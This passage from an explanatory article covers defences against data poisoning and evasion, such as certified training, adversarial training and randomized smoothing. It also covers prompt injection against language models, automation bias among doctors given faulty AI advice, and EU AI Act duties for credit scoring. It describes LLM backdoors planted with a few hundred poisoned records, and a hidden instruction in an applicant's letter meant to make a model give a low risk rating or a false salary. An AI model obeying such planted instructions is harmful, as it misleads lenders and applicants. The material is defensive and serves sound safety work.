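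The proof also covers honest mistakes, as long as they affect no more than 20 models. It would not help if a wrong mapping had corrupted every part of the data. Training each model on about 99 files instead of 10,000 also lowers accuracy.

The number of models the bank must train grows with the number of false records it wants to withstand. Guaranteeing a decision against 250 false records, which were enough to create a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, would take at least 501 models that all agree. Few developers could afford to train a large language model 501 times. Vassilev and colleagues describe applying such methods to very large models as an unsolved problem.

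### Robust training and certified bounds for live inputs

Adversarial training is the main defense against evasion. Developers attack the model while they train it and add the altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. The model learns to give the right answer despite the changes. Training against stronger attacks makes the model better at resisting later ones, but each attack takes computing time.

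*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the best published results, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The network classified about 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, and about 74% when an attacker could shift every colour value by up to 3% of its range. Ordinary networks can reach about 99% on unaltered pictures, but the same attack reduces their accuracy to almost zero. The robust network therefore loses about five percentage points on unaltered pictures and gains more than 70 on attacked ones, which is worthwhile if attacks are common but not if they are very rare.

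The result applies only to small changes in pixels. It says nothing about a sticker on a road sign or a forged payslip.

Randomized smoothing offers a proof. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and gives the most common answer. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of s in every variable and a share p of the copies gets the winning answer. No change shorter than this length can then alter the decision:

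protected length = s × z(p)

Here z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the average, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The length of a change is again the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

In the loan model, suppose the noise is 0.5 and the model refuses 97.7% of the noisy copies of an applicant's data. Since z(0.977) is 2, the protected length is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Forging her monthly income as 4,600 instead of 3,500 changes the data by 0.73 units, so it cannot reverse the refusal. If the bank's software also recalculates her ratio of debt payments to income, the length of the combined change is slightly more than 1.0, and the guarantee no longer applies.

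Noise of 0.5 blurs every monthly income by about 750, including those of honest applicants. The method also gives no useful guarantee to people near the threshold, because no proof can show that a decision is safe from a change that would reverse it. If honest scores have a spread of 1.0 and the threshold is one spread below the average, a change of length 1.0 can reverse the decision for about 48% of applicants.

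Formal verification uses software to prove mathematically that a trained network gives the same answer for every input within set limits. It requires too much computation for most large networks and doesn't support every operation they use.

### NIST's assessment of existing defences

Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up. They add that all three trade accuracy for robustness, and that achieving both remains an open problem. A model trained for robustness may also treat groups less fairly. There is usually no mathematically best compromise, so an organisation has to decide which of these properties matters most for its purpose.

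Targeted poisoning has been called "notoriously challenging to defend against". Researchers have proved that no general defence exists against poisoning aimed at a subgroup. Others have described backdoors that no test could detect even in theory, though it is unclear whether anyone could use them in practice. Building a reliable detector for altered inputs is as hard as building a model that classifies those inputs correctly.

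Developers can defend a language model against prompt injection by training it to give some instructions priority over others, marking untrusted text in the prompt or filtering instructions out of documents. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that none of these defences offers full protection and advise designers to assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed.

A bank could follow this advice by using two models with different permissions. The first reads the employer's letter and may return only a number for the salary. The second assesses the application and does not receive the letter, so a hidden instruction to give a low risk rating cannot reach it. The instruction could still make the first model return a false salary, so the bank would have to check that number like any other.

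Testing is still useful despite these limits, because it can help close the easy routes of attack. Attacks then take more effort, and many attackers will give up. But researchers test defences under such different assumptions that their results often can't be compared, so a bank can't simply choose the method with the highest score.

### Reviewers who receive wrong advice

Medicine has the best evidence on how well human review works, because researchers can give doctors wrong advice on cases with known answers.

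*Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell sharply on those 12, even among very experienced radiologists.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Sound AI predictions with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points.

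About half of the clinicians also saw explanations of what the model had used. Some of these explanations showed that it relied on irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians still did not recover from the bad advice. Explanations help only when reviewers recognise that the model's reasons are bad.

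*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult prepared recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. One group received sound recommendations, while the other group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

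| Study | Reviewers | Comparison | Accuracy without the faulty advice | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 27 radiologists in all | Correct or wrong suggestion | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 27 radiologists in all | Correct or wrong suggestion | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | No advice or biased advice | 73.0% | 61.7% |
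| Trial in Pakistan | 44 doctors | All advice sound or half of it faulty | 84.9% | 73.3% |

The last row understates the harm from faulty advice because it averages all six cases, and both groups received sound advice in three of them. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the group given faulty advice scored about 23 points lower on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

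Wrong advice misled far fewer doctors in a newer trial. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, randomly assigned 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, to work with or without suggestions from GPT-5. Participants listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it. They changed only one of 69 correct first answers to a wrong one after an incorrect suggestion.

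The AI group in this trial had to answer before seeing GPT-5's suggestion, which may have made the doctors less willing to change their answers. The figure of one in 69 is probably too favourable. The group answered roughly half of the 556 cases and was right at first in 25.4% of them, or about 70. The 69 therefore seem to include cases where GPT-5 confirmed a correct answer and so could not have misled the doctors. When the doctors were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected themselves in only 85 of 178 cases. GPT-5 alone did better than the doctors did with its help.

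*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people with AI usually did better than people alone. On average, however, people with AI did slightly worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### Citations and warnings

One possible safeguard is to show reviewers the sources behind an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 doctors from 21 countries. The doctors answered 16 questions each about skin diseases, then saw a language model's answer with its citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

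In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. When the doctors judged that none of the citations supported the model's answer, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. A citation can be genuine and still not support the conclusion. The comparison does not prove that the citations caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign the ratings at random. A doctor who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more inclined to judge that its citations supported it.

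A warning on individual cases may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI received six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it faulty. One group was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been in benchmark tests and saw a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both measures together, so it does not show which one helped.

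Another option is to withhold advice when the model is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) states in its full title that this also increases false negatives, which in medicine are cases of missed disease.

### What the reviewers could see

In nearly all of these studies, the advice was wrong but the evidence was sound. The radiologists had the mammogram, and the doctors in Pakistan had the full case description and their usual reference works, so both groups had the information they needed to reject the advice.

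Clinicians can also fail under these conditions in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, even though the correct tracing was available to them, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment.

The accuracy figures in the table above measure how well people reject a wrong conclusion drawn from correct data. A reviewer's task is harder when the record is wrong, as with the forged scans and the outdated classification in Minab, so these figures are closer to a best case for human review.

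The traffic light has the same weakness. Three models can catch a fourth model's error if the case description is correct, but if it contains another patient's potassium result, all four will reason from the wrong number and the light may well be green.

Researchers could measure how much a review gains from independent evidence by planting an error in a case file and comparing two groups of doctors. One group would see only the file, while the other could also repeat a blood test or talk to the patient. A bank could run the same experiment with loan officers, allowing only some of them to phone the applicant's employer.

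Phoning takes far longer than reading a screen. If each call takes ten minutes, checking all 10,000 of the bank's daily applications would take about 1,700 hours a day. The bank might instead call about a random 2% of applications, plus any whose approval or refusal depended on a single field. The random sample matters because a forger who knows which cases the bank selects will make sure his is not among them.

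### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 10, developers of these systems must manage how they collect, label and clean training and testing data, and must check the data for gaps and biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

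Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup plans are one suggested way to achieve this. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against poisoning and against inputs designed to mislead the model. Neither article sets a maximum error rate or names a method that would be enough.

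Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Faulty advice misled many of the doctors in Pakistan even though they had learned to evaluate AI output critically.

These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover military systems.

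In May 2025, US security agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, a voluntary guide to protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. They recommend that organisations track where data come from, check digital fingerprints to detect alterations, digitally sign approved changes, restrict access and keep reassessing the risks. The guide also covers changes that make incoming data differ from the data a model learned from, which can happen without an attack.

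| Measure | Status | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Training data as free of errors as possible | EU duty from December 2027 for credit scoring | The harm depends on which records are wrong, so a low error rate alone proves little |
| Measures against poisoning and evasion | EU duty from the same date, where appropriate | Proofs against small changes or few false records, at a cost in accuracy |
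| Reviewers who know about automation bias | EU duty from the same date | Trained doctors still followed much of the faulty advice |
| Signatures and provenance records | Voluntary guidance | Reliable detection of later changes, but not of data that were false when signed |
| Independent evidence for reviewers | Not a specific duty in Articles 10 or 15 | Plausible from the failures at Minab and with forged scans, but trials have hardly tested it |

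A bank can document its data checks, security measures and reviewer training without knowing whether they stop wrong decisions. A regulator could learn more by asking the bank to plant three kinds of fault in a copy of its system: random typing errors, a wrong mapping for one payroll firm's data, and forgeries by someone who knows the checks. The bank would then report how many of each its safeguards caught and how many honest applicants they delayed.
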